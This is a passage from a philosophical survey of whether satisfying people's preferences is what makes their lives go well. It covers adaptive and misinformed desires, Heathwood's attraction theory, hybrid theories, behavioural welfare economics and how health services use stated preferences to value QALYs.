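This works less well if Marta never preferred school. Perhaps her mother was a servant in the same house, and by the age of twelve Marta already wanted only to be a servant there too. We would then have to appeal to what she would have wanted with a different upbringing, which is an idealisation, or say that schooling is good for children whatever they want. Irena may be in the same position, since her family had never let girls handle money.

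### An unjust cause and a present benefit

Many people intuitively think something is wrong with Marta's preference. The problem could be that someone caused it unjustly, or that satisfying it does her no good now. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the other.

In Breakey's example, Amy's parents hoped to get rich from her tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and still loves the game. She enjoys the exercise and the competition, and she plays very well. Her preference came from exploitation, but banning her from the court would still be a real loss to her. Discounting her desire because of its history would add to what her parents had already taken from her.

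Satisfying a preference can also be harmful even when the preference has a good origin. Lonnie's craving for milk came from his mother's care, but drinking milk would have made him worse.

Irena's family wronged her by teaching her that girls must not handle money, whatever she wants now. That doesn't settle whether it is good for her to have her brothers manage it. If she has thought about it, doesn't consider herself inferior and is glad to be rid of the work, her case seems similar to Amy's. Her desire should then count, which would change the verdict back in favour of the village.

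Another reason for doubt doesn't depend on where the desire came from. Someone who controls Irena's money can frustrate many of her other desires. In one version of her story, the brothers refused to pay a builder to remove the mould. If that is typical of them, the arrangement may satisfy a desire worth 6 and frustrate others worth far more over the next forty years. The table of her five desires left out those later ones. Preferences that people learn under oppression often affect the rest of their lives in this way, unlike Amy's tennis, because they tend to let somebody else make the decisions.

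### What follows for paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good and against her wishes. Because Marta's preference had an unjust cause, we have a complaint against whoever caused it. But the injustice alone doesn't entitle anyone to overrule Marta, who has already spent most of her life doing what other people decided for her.

Frustrating a preference may harm a person even if satisfying it does her no good. Dismissing Marta from the house to free her would deprive her of her home, her income and most of the people she knows. Officials who are allowed to set aside any preference they consider adaptive may also make mistakes, because they can use the label against Joel, who is right about his own life, as easily as against anyone else.

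We can do much to help people in Marta's position without overruling them. Schools, safe jobs and a place to go for women who leave violent husbands add options without removing any. They also help to settle the factual questions, because once Jayamma can be promoted, we can learn whether she was bargaining. Nussbaum takes this approach for adults. She asks governments to make sure that people can have the things on her list, but leaves people free to turn them down. Khader asks development workers to discuss a suspect preference with the people who hold it before acting on their suspicion, and expects that many will revise such preferences once they have better conditions and a chance to think. Minimum wage laws do restrict the bargains a servant can make, but they mainly prevent employers from profiting from how little she has learned to ask for.

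Children are different because their preferences are still taking shape. Marta was twelve, and somebody was going to influence hers whatever happened. Sending her to school against her wishes would have been paternalistic, but it would have given her more options later than going into service did.

Breakey gives adaptive preferences full weight in a person's own life but is cautious about giving them some political roles. If a council decides not to build a village school because the local servants say they have no use for one, it is relying on preferences that, like the fox's, formed because the option was out of reach, since earlier councils never built a school either. Marta's contentment is a good reason to let her keep her kitchen, but it doesn't justify denying younger girls an education.

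## Counting actual desires or adding objective goods instead

If wanting something is what makes it good for a person, it is unclear why only some of their wants should count. Launderers usually answer that the theory gives wrong results without conditions on which wants count. It seems to imply, for example, that the thirsty walker benefits from drinking from the polluted river. But to know that a result is wrong, a launderer needs some idea of what is good for the walker, and that idea cannot come from the theory she is correcting. She could drop the conditions and try to show that the results were not wrong after all, or she could admit that some things are worth wanting and others are not.

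### Why improve on what people want?

David Enoch pressed the challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005), and Sobel sets out his argument in detail before replying. New batteries make a watch a better guide to the time only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. On a preference satisfaction theory, what is good for a person does depend on her desires, so there is no independent truth for better-informed desires to match. Enoch concludes that the theory cannot use the natural reason for idealising.

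Enoch considers other reasons for idealising too. One is that idealised theories may fit our judgements about particular cases better, but many possible theories could do that, and Enoch thinks a theory needs something else in its favour. Another is that people trust their desires more after picturing an option fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are facts about value to discover. He makes one concession, to theorists who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt and Railton, present their theories as revisions of this kind, so Enoch has conceded a good deal.

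Enoch also asks Donald Hubin and Robert Noggle, who both filter actual desires, why some desires count and others do not. Hubin counts only intrinsic desires. This restriction seems easy to defend, because counting both the wish to hear the Pixies and the wish to press the button to hear them would count one want twice. Noggle gives priority to desires that a person identifies with. This is close to the endorsement condition, and its defenders have to explain why identifying with a desire should give it authority.

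Sobel thinks Enoch overlooks the best reason for idealising, which is that accurate information ensures that a person's desire is for the option as it actually is. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is nothing like the one she would get, and we might say afterwards that she never really wanted the actual marriage. This reason for idealising doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether the marriage would be good for her.

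He also doubts that idealisers choose their conditions to get the answers they already want. Full information would be an odd choice for someone trying to rig the results, because critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want. He does not accept that only actual desires can keep a person's good from being alien to her. Travellers who ask locals which restaurants are good do not feel threatened by the desires they will form when they hear the answer. An addict may feel much more alienated from a craving he already has than the travellers do from those future desires.

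Sobel's main reason supports ignoring a mistaken desire better than it supports adding a new one. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, so she has no desire based on a mistake about what it is like. His reason also doesn't support the other three conditions. The father who wants his daughter treated, the addict who hates his craving, and the servant Marta, who takes pride in serving, may all understand exactly what they want.

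### The polluted river

Heathwood counts the walker's desire and denies that the case is a problem. He distinguishes two ways something can be bad for a person. It is intrinsically bad if, of two lives otherwise exactly alike, the one containing it is worse. It is bad all things considered if the person's life would be worse with it than without it. Satisfying a desire can therefore be intrinsically good but bad all things considered.

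Suppose the walker's desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 10. Over the following week, he will also have desires with a total strength of 60, such as to finish his walk and eat with friends, and the illness would frustrate all of them.

| | First few minutes | Following week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | +10 | −60 | −50 |
| Stays thirsty | −10 | +60 | +50 |

If the rest of his life would be the same either way, the life in which he stays thirsty is better by 100, so a theory that counts every actual desire agrees that drinking is bad for him. During the first few minutes, before he falls ill, the only difference is whether his throat is wet or parched. Heathwood thinks the walker is plainly better off during those minutes if he drinks.

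He treats the dentist's drill in the same way. A patient who avoids it gets toothache and cannot eat some meals, so avoiding it is bad for him on the whole. But if the patient were going to die straight after the appointment whatever he did, he would do better to skip it and spend his last minutes on something he wanted to do.

The walker's ignorance explains why he drinks, but not why drinking is bad for him. Likewise, Irena's ignorance of the mould explains why she wants to live in the house, but not why living there would be bad for her. With all five of her desires counted, staying scored +2 and moving −2. If illness from the mould would frustrate later desires worth 40, which she would satisfy if she moved, staying scores −38 and moving +38. Moving to the city now scores higher, even though we haven't required her desires to be informed.

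### Mistakes that never come to light

Comparing whole lives helps less when a mistake has no bad effects later. Imagine a collector who treasures a letter because she thinks Keats wrote it. It is a forgery, but she never finds out, and her desire to keep it stays satisfied until she dies.

The blog post *Desires based on false beliefs* (2010) suggests that such desires are usually conditional. The collector wants to keep the letter if Keats wrote it, so keeping a forgery does not give her what she wants. In the unusual case where she wants to keep it whoever wrote it, but would lose the desire on learning the truth, the post's argument implies that she does get what she wants. It also implies that the effect of the truth on her is merely causal and has no bearing on what she should do now. Neither case gives us a reason to replace her desire with an informed one.

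Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, also defends a simple theory on which people are well off when they get what they actually desire. The knowledge-modified theory instead uses the desires they would have with full information. Murphy argues that two considerations that seem to favour the modified theory do not justify the modification: people have some desires only because they believe something false, and lack others only because they do not know something true. He argues that the simple theory has a principled way to handle false beliefs.

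A defender of actual desires can deal with missing knowledge by counting someone's desire for pineapple once she has tasted it, without assuming that she had the desire before.

### Advertising and disappointment

Sidgwick saw that people often lose interest in things as soon as they get them. He compared such things to Dead Sea apples, "mere dust and ashes in the eating". He thought full information would solve the problem by letting people foresee the disappointment. Heathwood solves it more simply by requiring that a desire overlap in time with its object. If an insomniac orders a haircutting kit late at night and no longer wants it when it arrives, his desire and its object never overlap, so he gains nothing.

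If the insomniac is glad to see the kit and goes on liking it, Heathwood says it benefits him, however the desire arose. If he went over his budget to buy it, the purchase may still be bad for him all things considered. A critic might say that the advertisement gave him an inauthentic desire, at odds with his true self. Heathwood thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of the insomniac's other desires, which Heathwood's account already counts.

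That seems right about the haircutting kit but too hasty as a general claim. Marta's wish to serve conflicts with few of her other desires, because she learned most of them in the same house. Someone who thinks her wish is inauthentic must mean something other than that it conflicts with her other desires, so comparing it with them will not show whether it is inauthentic.

### Smoking and dinosaurs

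By 2019 Heathwood had concluded that the theory needed a restriction of its own. He borrows a case from Justin Gosling, who has been working all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from an acquaintance in deep depression, and Gosling goes to visit him with a sinking heart. In one sense Gosling wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk, since he went freely, but in another sense he did not want to visit at all.

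Heathwood calls the first kind of wanting behavioural desire, a disposition to try to bring something about. The second is genuine attraction, in which the prospect appeals to the person and arouses some enthusiasm. He thinks only genuine attraction matters for wellbeing, which is how he deals with Pig Slice.

His example of a smoker shows the difference this makes. The man resolves to quit and has intense cravings for a month, but resists them because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. Suppose that each day his craving has a strength of 6 and his wish not to smoke has a strength of 7. If both count, abstaining scores 7 − 6 = +1 a day, or +30 for the month. The theory then implies that this was a fairly good month for him, although he hopes never to repeat it. If he is not attracted to abstaining and only the craving counts, the month scores −180. If quitting also gives him extra years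 worth a net 2,000, abstaining then scores +1,820 overall, against +180 for smoking, so quitting was still good for him.

In a variant, he dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, so it seems that he would have been better off smoking. The attraction theory gives the same result, with +180 for smoking and −180 for abstaining, but a theory that counts both desires still implies that abstaining is better. An information condition could account for this case, since a man who knew about the aneurysm would probably not have quit. But it does not explain why the month was bad for the man who survives, because his wish to quit is well informed.

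One could also reply that the smoker wants to abstain only as a means to staying healthy, so the usual restriction to intrinsic desires already handles the case. That reply doesn't work for another case, which Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and now wants not to be eaten by one. She would give up almost anything else she wants that day to avoid it, so her behavioural desire is enormously strong, and it is certain to be satisfied. Yet her day is no better than if she had never overheard the remark. Heathwood's explanation is that she feels no relief or enthusiasm about escaping a danger she never believed in.

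### What attraction leaves unsolved

Restricting the theory to desires that involve genuine attraction does not remove every troubling case. You may sincerely hope that the stranger you met recovers, and still hope so when it happens. Heathwood admitted in 2005 that the simplest version of his theory was probably false because of desires like this one, and his later restriction does not exclude them. Lukas defends an unrestricted theory in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*. He says he aims only to persuade people drawn to desire theories that such cases are not enough reason to give it up.

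Depression raises the opposite problem. Suppose that for some months nothing attracts or repels a man, but he still thinks it worthwhile to see his sister and makes himself visit her every Sunday. On Heathwood's theory, his wellbeing for those months is zero, because he has no desires of the relevant kind to satisfy or frustrate. The theory can explain why the illness is bad for him, since without it he would have many satisfied desires. But it also implies that the visits do him no good at the time, and that he is no worse off than someone in a dreamless sleep. Many people would find the first implication hard to accept, and more would reject the second.

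It isn't clear that Heathwood has escaped Enoch's challenge, since he too counts some desires and ignores others. He argues partly that the restriction gives the right answers in four kinds of problem case, but Enoch considers that sort of support insufficient. Heathwood also has other support, since many philosophers working on action and free will drew the same distinction for their own purposes, and it fits Railton's principle about what a person finds attractive.

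### The grass-counter

John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and lawns. We can suppose that he knows everything relevant about grass and about the other lives open to him, that he is glad to be someone who has this desire, and that nobody oppressed him or limited his options. His desire is also about what he himself does. It meets all four conditions, so if his life is a poor one for him, the conditions are too weak even when we impose them together.

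Rawls accepted that counting grass is this man's good. Heathwood agrees, and suggests that the activity is pointless in the sense that it lacks excellence. "Pointless" can't mean that counting fails to achieve some further purpose, because the man wants it for its own sake. Nor can it just mean morally neutral, since playing the piano and climbing rocks are morally neutral too. Heathwood suggests that excellence is a separate scale on which we judge lives, like virtue or dignity. The grass-counter's life ranks low on that scale without being bad for him, and stopping him from counting might well harm him.

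The point about keeping him off the lawn is persuasive, but it compares two options for a man who already has this desire. It does not show that he is as well off as someone who wants friends and music just as strongly and gets them. Heathwood addresses that comparison with an example of twins in a dentist's waiting room. One relishes the piped music while the other listens to a Mozart piano concerto on headphones, and their desires are equally strong. Heathwood holds that the twins are equally well off for that hour.

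He adds that the Mozart lover may do better over a lifetime, because piped music becomes boring and people who learn to love Mozart may come to want his music more intensely than anyone wants the piped kind. But someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets may be better off with cheap tastes.

Parents would be dismayed if their daughter gave up everything to count grass, however content she was. Heathwood attributes this to people wanting more than wellbeing for those they love. A defender of objective goods replies that the parents are dismayed for her sake, which suggests they think she is missing something good for her. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Barrett's example of the mother with the debauched son suggests that people can want something for someone's sake without thinking it would make that person better off.

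Mariqueo-Russell, who defends counting all actual desires, argues that nothing guarantees that idealising or restricting desires will solve the problem cases. On this view, a further condition on desires that doesn't mention worth might fail to exclude the grass-counter.

### Saying what one sees in it

In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Donald Bruckner (2016) discusses desires to count grass, collect a giant heap of lint and copy out *War and Peace* by hand. He argues that satisfying such a desire contributes to someone's wellbeing if and only if they can give what the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called a desirability characterisation, a description that makes clear to others what attracts them to it. A grass-counter could meet this condition by saying that he loves the quiet and the moment he learns exactly how many blades are in a lawn that looked endless, but not by saying only that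 he wants to count.

In *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* (2016), Eden Lin replies that being attracted to the thing is enough, and that the ability to describe the attraction does not help explain why satisfying the desire is good. He also thinks the two accounts pick out the same desires. Bruckner and Wolf answer in *Belief, Desire, and Giving and Asking for Reasons* that the accounts match because of what it is to have a desire, and that Lin has only restated Bruckner's account.

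The case of babies makes Lin's version more plausible. A hungry baby is attracted to milk and cannot describe anything, and it would be strange if milk began to benefit her in a new way once she learned to talk. Bruckner considers this objection and another, that a successful description must mention either pleasure or some good feature of the thing, which would turn his account into hedonism or an objective theory. The second objection is harder to avoid. A sadist can probably supply a description if it only has to make the attraction intelligible, but if it has to show that the thing is worth wanting, the theory relies on a standard of worth.

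### Worth and wanting together

Objective list theories explicitly include claims about what is worth having. Lauinger explains in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* that they work at two levels. The first is a list of basic goods, such as accomplishment, friendship, health, knowledge, pleasure and the experience of beauty. The second is the particular instances of those goods, which differ from person to person. Learning to walk, for example, is an accomplishment for a baby but not for most adults. These theories can therefore fit individuals quite closely, but they still imply that friendship is good for someone who has no interest in it.

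People do say that something is good for you whether you like it or not. Lauinger thinks they usually mean that it is good as a means. A patient who hates her medicine still wants the health it brings. He takes this to support hybrid theories, on which a thing benefits someone only if it is good independently of their attitudes and they also have some positive attitude towards it. Robert Adams requires the person to enjoy something excellent, and Stephen Darwall requires them to appreciate something of value. Lauinger requires desire:

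1. A basic good is part of someone's wellbeing if and only if they desire that good.
2. A particular thing is part of their wellbeing if and only if it is an instance of a basic good for them and it satisfies a desire they have, even if only the general desire for that good.

The second clause allows for pleasant surprises. Someone who desires the experience of beauty can benefit from hearing a song she did not know existed.

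Under this theory, the grass-counter benefits from any pleasure he takes in counting, if he desires pleasure, but not from the counting itself unless it is an accomplishment. Lauinger would allow objections only from cases that we have good evidence could occur in a world like ours, so he dismisses the case of a man who wants to eat razor blades. His rule might also exclude the grass-counter, but plenty of real people want money or fame for its own sake. Someone who already knows everything about money may still want more of it, and a racist who was taught as a child that black people are inferior could still want them to suffer after learning every relevant fact. An information condition would let these desires count, but a hybrid theory excludes them.

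However, this restriction implies that devoted fans benefit only from the pleasure they take in their football team's victory, because the victory itself is not on anyone's list of basic goods. Overvold's condition had the same implication, so anyone who thought it wrong there should also think it wrong here.

### When the desire is missing

Defenders of objective lists object that hybrid theories are not objective enough. David Brink argued that a shallow life is bad for a person with normal abilities, and even worse if the person aspires to it after informed reflection. He was criticising idealised desire theories, but Lauinger recognises that the objection also applies to his own hybrid theory. It implies that friendship and health are no part of a person's wellbeing if that person does not want them.

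Lauinger replies that such people are very rare, because nearly everyone has stable desires for all the basic goods. If a man takes the subway to see paintings and, another time, flies to the mountains for the view, a general desire for beauty explains both trips better than two unconnected desires would. Most people rarely notice such general desires, but their behaviour is good evidence that they have them.

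Lauinger argues that people who seem to lack a basic desire usually have it. A recluse may want friendship but avoid people because she fears being hurt, or because company would disrupt her routine. A severely depressed student who stays in bed may still want to accomplish something but expect to fail. Someone with anorexia wants to be healthy but misjudges what a healthy body looks like. Lauinger accepts that some people with severe autism probably have no desire for friendship. But he believes they are also unable to take part in it, and argues that a good cannot be part of someone's wellbeing if they cannot take part in it.

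These explanations are plausible one at a time, but together they make the claim hard to test. Whenever someone avoids a basic good, Lauinger can say they dislike something that comes with it. His last reply also doesn't cover a person who could enjoy friendship but has never wanted it. He starts by assuming that everyone has the desire, so he would ask for strong evidence that such a person exists. If he is right that there are almost no such people, hybrid and objective list theories will agree on which basic goods matter for nearly everyone. Requiring desire then answers the worry about alienation, but it seldom changes what is good for anyone.

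### Which conditions depend on a theory of the good

Critics such as Arthur Ripstein and Hallvard Lillehammer suspect that theorists who launder preferences rely on a theory of the good without saying so. Sobel's ice cream test suggests that a condition avoids this problem if a theorist could have a reason to adopt it before seeing which preferences it excludes. Cleansing the taster's palate is one such condition.

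By this standard, the modest form of the information condition is not suspect. Anyone choosing between two houses has a reason to learn which one is full of mould, whatever she then decides. The suspicion is fairer when theorists adjust the condition after seeing what it implies, for instance by choosing one way of making a person fully informed because its results seem right. It is also fair if they say that anyone who properly appreciates friendship must want it, and treat a lack of interest as proof of poor understanding.

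A theorist could also have a reason to count only self-regarding preferences that doesn't depend on cases, since she needs to distinguish what benefits a person from what the person wants for others. To do this, she needs a view about where a person's own good ends, but not a list of goods. Her account becomes circular, in the way Schwartz identified and Barrett tried to avoid, only if she draws the line by asking which preferences are in the person's interest.

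When a theory counts only the desires a person endorses, the standard usually comes from that person. Suppose Owen loves dancing but is ashamed of it, and calmly judges it worthless. A theory that discounts his desire to dance for this reason relies on his idea of the good, not the theorist's. The theorist would be relying on her own idea if she dismissed his shame as indoctrination so that the desire still counted.

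The charge is hardest to answer for the condition about oppression. A rule against preferences that adapted without the person noticing would avoid the charge, but the rules that best separate Marta from Joel, the wheelchair basketball coach, rely on values such as equal worth or flourishing. A theorist who relies on flourishing has in effect adopted a hybrid theory. Dorsey argued that such a standard applies whether or not a preference adapted to anything, so the theorist should also say whether the grass-counter's life meets it.

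## Finding informed preferences from what people choose

An official deciding whether to pay for a new drug can't simply stipulate that people are well informed, as a philosopher can stipulate that the grass-counter knows everything relevant about grass. The official has only people's choices, their answers to surveys and the amounts they will pay for things. Cost-benefit analysis treats willingness to pay as a sign of what people prefer, and the satisfaction of their preferences as a measure of their welfare, the economists' usual word for wellbeing. If only informed and self-interested preferences count, economists need some way to infer them from people's choices.

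### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson think that when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. Welfare economics can therefore use this method without its usual defence, which assumes that welfare is preference satisfaction. They reject that theory because people often prefer things for other people's sake, and even selfish people prefer what is worse for them when they believe something false.

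Launderers impose much the same conditions, but for a different purpose. If a desire rests on a false belief, a launderer leaves it out of the sum that makes up the person's good. An economist who holds the evidential view treats the desire as unreliable evidence of that good and looks for better evidence. She also has an easy answer to Enoch, who asked why anyone would improve on what people want. On her view, a person's good does not depend on their preferences, so informing those preferences can make them better evidence of it, just as new batteries can make a watch more accurate.

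Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies that satisfying preferences constitutes wellbeing, even when the preferences are "informed, rational, and generally spruced up". He also warns against making the link true by definition. If "preference" meant a ranking by expected benefit to oneself, people would always prefer what they thought was good for them. But economists use the word for an overall comparison based on everything a person cares about. In this sense, the father in Schwartz's example prefers that his daughter have the treatment, although it is worse for him.

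The main objection is that we can't check whether preferences are good evidence of wellbeing without some other way to tell what is good for people, just as we can't check a thermometer without some other way to tell the temperature. In a 2015 critical note in *Economics and Philosophy*, Sarch discusses whether Hausman and McPherson can defend the evidential link without a theory of welfare. Fumagalli cites the note in arguing that they cannot easily do so. For example, the grass-counter is pursuing his own interest, but to say whether he is a good judge of it, we must first decide whether counting grass is good for him.

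Hausman concedes that economists need some notion of what is good for people, but he doesn't think they must wait for a finished theory, because they already know that health, happiness and enjoyment usually contribute to welfare. Fumagalli answers that such generalities don't help in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree. He adds that the evidential view has limited use, since Hausman accepts that people often fail to meet its conditions.

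Hausman's reply seems good enough for many policies. People could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice long before anyone had a theory of heat, and preventing cholera is good for people on every theory of welfare. But we hardly need to consult preferences to judge policies like that. We need them more when a policy promotes one good but damages another, as when a new road shortens journeys but destroys a wood. We can't tell from the generalities whether people are weighing those two goods well.

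### Choices that depend on the shelf

Economists must decide what to do when a person's choices conflict, whether preferences constitute welfare or only indicate it. For example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at eye level, though few care where the food is placed. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method for such cases in 2007 and 2009. Thoma (2021) explains and defends it in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*.

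The analyst records each choice, the options on offer and the ancillary conditions, which are features of the setting that may affect the choice but are irrelevant to welfare. She then takes two steps.

1. She discards choices that are clearly mistakes. In Bernheim's later version, a choice is a mistake if the person misdescribed the options to herself, in a way that conflicts with information available to her, and would otherwise have chosen something else.
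2. She ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Let C(S, d) be what the person chooses from the set of options S under conditions d. Then

x is better for her than y if and only if C(S, d) ≠ y for every recorded S and d where S contains both x and y.

Suppose Nadia, a vegetarian, buys a snack every day for a week.

| Day | On offer | At eye level | Nadia takes |
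|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Banana, chocolate, liquorice | Banana | Banana |
| Tuesday | Banana, chocolate, liquorice | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Wednesday | Banana, chocolate, liquorice | Liquorice | Banana |
| Thursday | Banana, chocolate, liquorice, mince pie | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Friday | Banana, chocolate, liquorice, mince pie | Chocolate | Mince pie |

On Thursday Nadia assumes that mince pies contain meat, although the label says they do not, so the analyst discards that day's choice. She reads the label on Friday. In the remaining four choices, Nadia always takes a pie when one is available, so the pie is better for her than the other three snacks. She never takes liquorice, even when it is at eye level, so the banana and the chocolate are both better for her than liquorice. The method cannot rank the banana against the chocolate, because her choice between them changed with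 their shelf position. If the analyst had kept Thursday's choice, the method could not have ranked the pie against the chocolate either.

The first step corrects only for information the person already had, so it is a weak form of the information condition. It would apply to Irena if a surveyor's report on the mould were lying unread in her kitchen. Lonnie had no way to know he was dehydrated, so the analyst would defer to his choice of milk.

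A single choice can undo the second step. If Nadia took the liquorice once the following Monday, out of curiosity, the analyst could no longer rank the banana or the chocolate above it. Bernheim accepts that the method may rank few options when people's choices are inconsistent throughout.

More seriously, the method detects an influence only if it varies. If the canteen always kept the chocolate at eye level, Nadia might take it every day, and the analyst would conclude that it was better for her than the banana. Marta, the servant who never learned to read, might turn down a book in every setting anyone tried. Because her choices would be consistent, the method would treat them as unambiguous.

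### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to recover the complete and consistent ranking that a person would have without her errors. Thoma gives the example of a 2001 study in which Bleichrodt and colleagues use a person's choices between gambles to estimate how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains, and how far she distorts probabilities. They treat both as biases, remove them, and take what is left as a measure of her welfare.

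Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Sugden developed the criticism in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, where he explains choices like Nadia's by attention. The shelf draws her attention to one feature of the food, such as its taste, and she gives that feature more weight. This explains Monday's banana and Tuesday's chocolate equally well, so we have no reason to suppose that Nadia also has a settled ranking which the shelf distorted on one of those days. Sugden also imagines a SuperReasoner with perfect information, rationality and willpower. He thinks her choices could vary with the setting too, since she would have the same feelings as anyone else.

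Sugden concludes that economists should rank menus instead of options. By his criterion, a person does better when she gains an option without losing any, so the canteen improved Nadia's position by adding the pie, even if she never takes one. The criterion also leaves large gaps, since it doesn't determine whether a choice of banana or chocolate would be better for her than a choice of banana or pie.

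Thoma agrees with much of the criticism and presents it as a dilemma about what a "true" preference is. If it is a mental state the person has now, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own present judgement, which is implausible for many of the inconsistencies that economists have found. If it is a preference the person would have in better circumstances, it may have little to do with what they want now.

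Her solution is to start from desires about the features of options. Nadia wants her food to be cheap, healthy and tasty. She ranks snacks only when she has to choose, and her choice is a mistake if another would have served those desires better. Sometimes none of the options is best. One snack may be healthy and tasty but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third cheap and healthy but bland. If Nadia's desires are too vague to settle how much money health is worth to her, an economist who names a correct choice is assuming more precision than her desires have.

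This explains why Bernheim and Rangel's gaps are reasonable without assuming a rational agent inside Nadia. A gap may exist because what she wants is vague, or because we lack evidence about which choice was the mistake. If she always chooses one thing over another, that suggests it serves her desires better however she balances them.

Thoma defends a view about what economists should defer to, which may differ from what is good for people. She uses "welfare" for any measure of how a policy affects individuals, and allows that we might defer to people's own views out of respect, even if they are wrong. This raises a worry about her proposal, which permits means paternalism, or overruling people about how to get what they want. If respect requires deferring to people who are wrong about their ends, it is unclear why respect would not also require deferring to people who are wrong about the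 means.

### Fumagalli's replies to five objections

Fumagalli defends the stronger claim that satisfying informed preferences is what welfare consists in, though he gives up both actual and ideal ones.

Fumagalli replies to the objection about inner rational agents that his conditions concern what a preference is like, not how it arose. We can check whether Nadia's preferences are transitive and take account of the label without asking what goes on inside her. Lukas Beck similarly separates rational structure from rational procedure in *The Econ within or the Econ above*. Fumagalli adds that people with informed and consistent preferences tend to do better. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a pound for each swap, and after three swaps she would be back where she started and three pounds poorer. She has a good reason to avoid such preferences, because they leave her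 with less of something she already wants, but this doesn't show which of the three she should give up.

That gap leads to the objection that nobody can reconstruct informed preferences, because there are usually several ways to make conflicting choices consistent. Critics point to saving for retirement, where it is hard to say which of a person's attitudes to the future is the right one. Fumagalli thinks such conflicts are rarely so widespread that economists can do nothing. They can start from the choices that do fit together and add other evidence, such as eye-tracking data on which options someone looked at, or factual questions that test whether she understood the choice. They can also settle for a range, which is enough for many decisions. Suppose Nadia will pay up to £2 for a pie under one presentation and only £1.20 under another. Buying it for £1 is good for her and buying it for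 £3 is not, but between £1.20 and £2 there is no verdict.

A critic might grant all this and still deny that satisfying an informed preference benefits anyone. Richard Kraut argues that something is not good for a person simply because she wants it after proper reflection. Fumagalli replies that his own theory leaves room for many goods. He says friendship can be good for someone in itself, and her informed preference for it can be what makes it so. He adds that many cases are uncontroversial, and that switching to another theory of welfare would not by itself avoid the disputed ones. This is his weakest reply, because Kraut's objection is about why things are good for people, and agreement about cases does not settle that. If preferring friendship and friendship's being good for us nearly always go together, the uncontroversial cases fit an objective list theory just as well.

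The fourth objection is that economists use "preference" in conflicting senses, some to mean a pattern of choices and others a mental attitude. Fumagalli thinks different senses suit different models, and that his conditions rule some senses out. This is reasonable advice about modelling, but he also holds that satisfying these preferences constitutes welfare. What is good for Nadia should not depend on which model an economist finds convenient. The information condition also seems to fit mental attitudes better. If a preference were only a pattern of choices, we could not say that Nadia took the chocolate on Thursday because of a false belief about the pie.

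The last objection is that economists should replace preferences with something more basic, such as the desires from which Thoma begins, or measurements of the brain. Fumagalli answers that desires can be just as vague, as Thoma admits, and that their advocates disagree about which desires are fundamental. He adds that similar brain processes can lead to choices that are good for people and to choices that are bad for them. He would instead refine preferences, for instance by separating those that depend on beliefs about an option's consequences from those that don't. With that refinement, his view seems to differ little from Thoma's. Her desires about taste, price and health are close to the intrinsic desires that philosophers count towards wellbeing, whereas economists' preferences are usually overall rankings of options.

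### Seven healthy years or ten in pain

Health services rely on stated preferences when they decide which treatments to fund. In an example from Måns Abrahamson's article for Erasmus University Rotterdam, researchers might ask members of the public whether they would rather live seven years in full health, or ten with moderate pain and moderate difficulty moving around and looking after themselves. The answers help determine quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which combine the length of life with its quality.

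If someone finds ten years in the worse state as good as seven healthy years, each year in that state is worth 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 of a healthy year. A drug that restored a patient in that state to full health for ten years would then add 10 − 7 = 3 QALYs. Suppose the drug costs £60,000, or £20,000 per QALY, and the health service pays up to £30,000 per QALY, so it funds the drug. If a different wording led people to treat ten years in the worse state as equal to eight and a half healthy ones, the drug would add only 1.5 QALYs. It would then cost £40,000 per QALY, and the health service would not fund it.

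Abrahamson doubts that most people can answer such questions well. They would need to know how pain and poor mobility would affect the projects they care about, and few have considered this. Since they have no settled view, a question's wording can easily sway them. He concludes that we should not trust these preferences without evidence that they are self-interested, correctly informed and carefully reasoned.

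He distinguishes two ways to launder preferences. Ex ante laundering improves the conditions before people state their preferences. Researchers can reword the question so that people answer for themselves, invite them to discuss it with others, let them repeat the task and learn from it, or show them answers that look problematic. Ex post laundering corrects the answers afterwards. Researchers can drop inconsistent responses, or build a statistical model of choice and replace the parts they regard as faulty.

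A mother might choose the ten painful years because her son is eight and she wants to see him reach eighteen. Her answer is well informed, but it may overstate how good those years would be for her. Before she answers, a researcher could ask her to disregard her son, but it is not obvious what her own interest would then include, because philosophers have struggled to define self-interest without circularity. After she answers, the researcher would have only a number, and could not tell whether it reflected concern for her son or a high tolerance of pain.

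An advantage of laundering beforehand is that the person gives the final answer, though whoever chooses the wording and runs the discussion can still push her towards a particular answer. Laundering afterwards is cheaper and doesn't change the interview, but the researcher must decide what counts as an error. People who dread losing their health, for example, may be overreacting to a loss or may care a great deal about their health. Abrahamson (2024) argues in *Permissible preference purification* that whether economists may correct a choice that varies with its context depends on what causes the variation. That seems right, but researchers can rarely tell the cause from survey answers alone.

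Another approach is to ask people who have lived in the state, such as Joel, the wheelchair basketball coach, because they have knowledge that most respondents lack. But anyone who discounts Joel's gladness as adaptive will discount his answers too, so asking him does not end the disagreement.

### Asking people to correct their own choices

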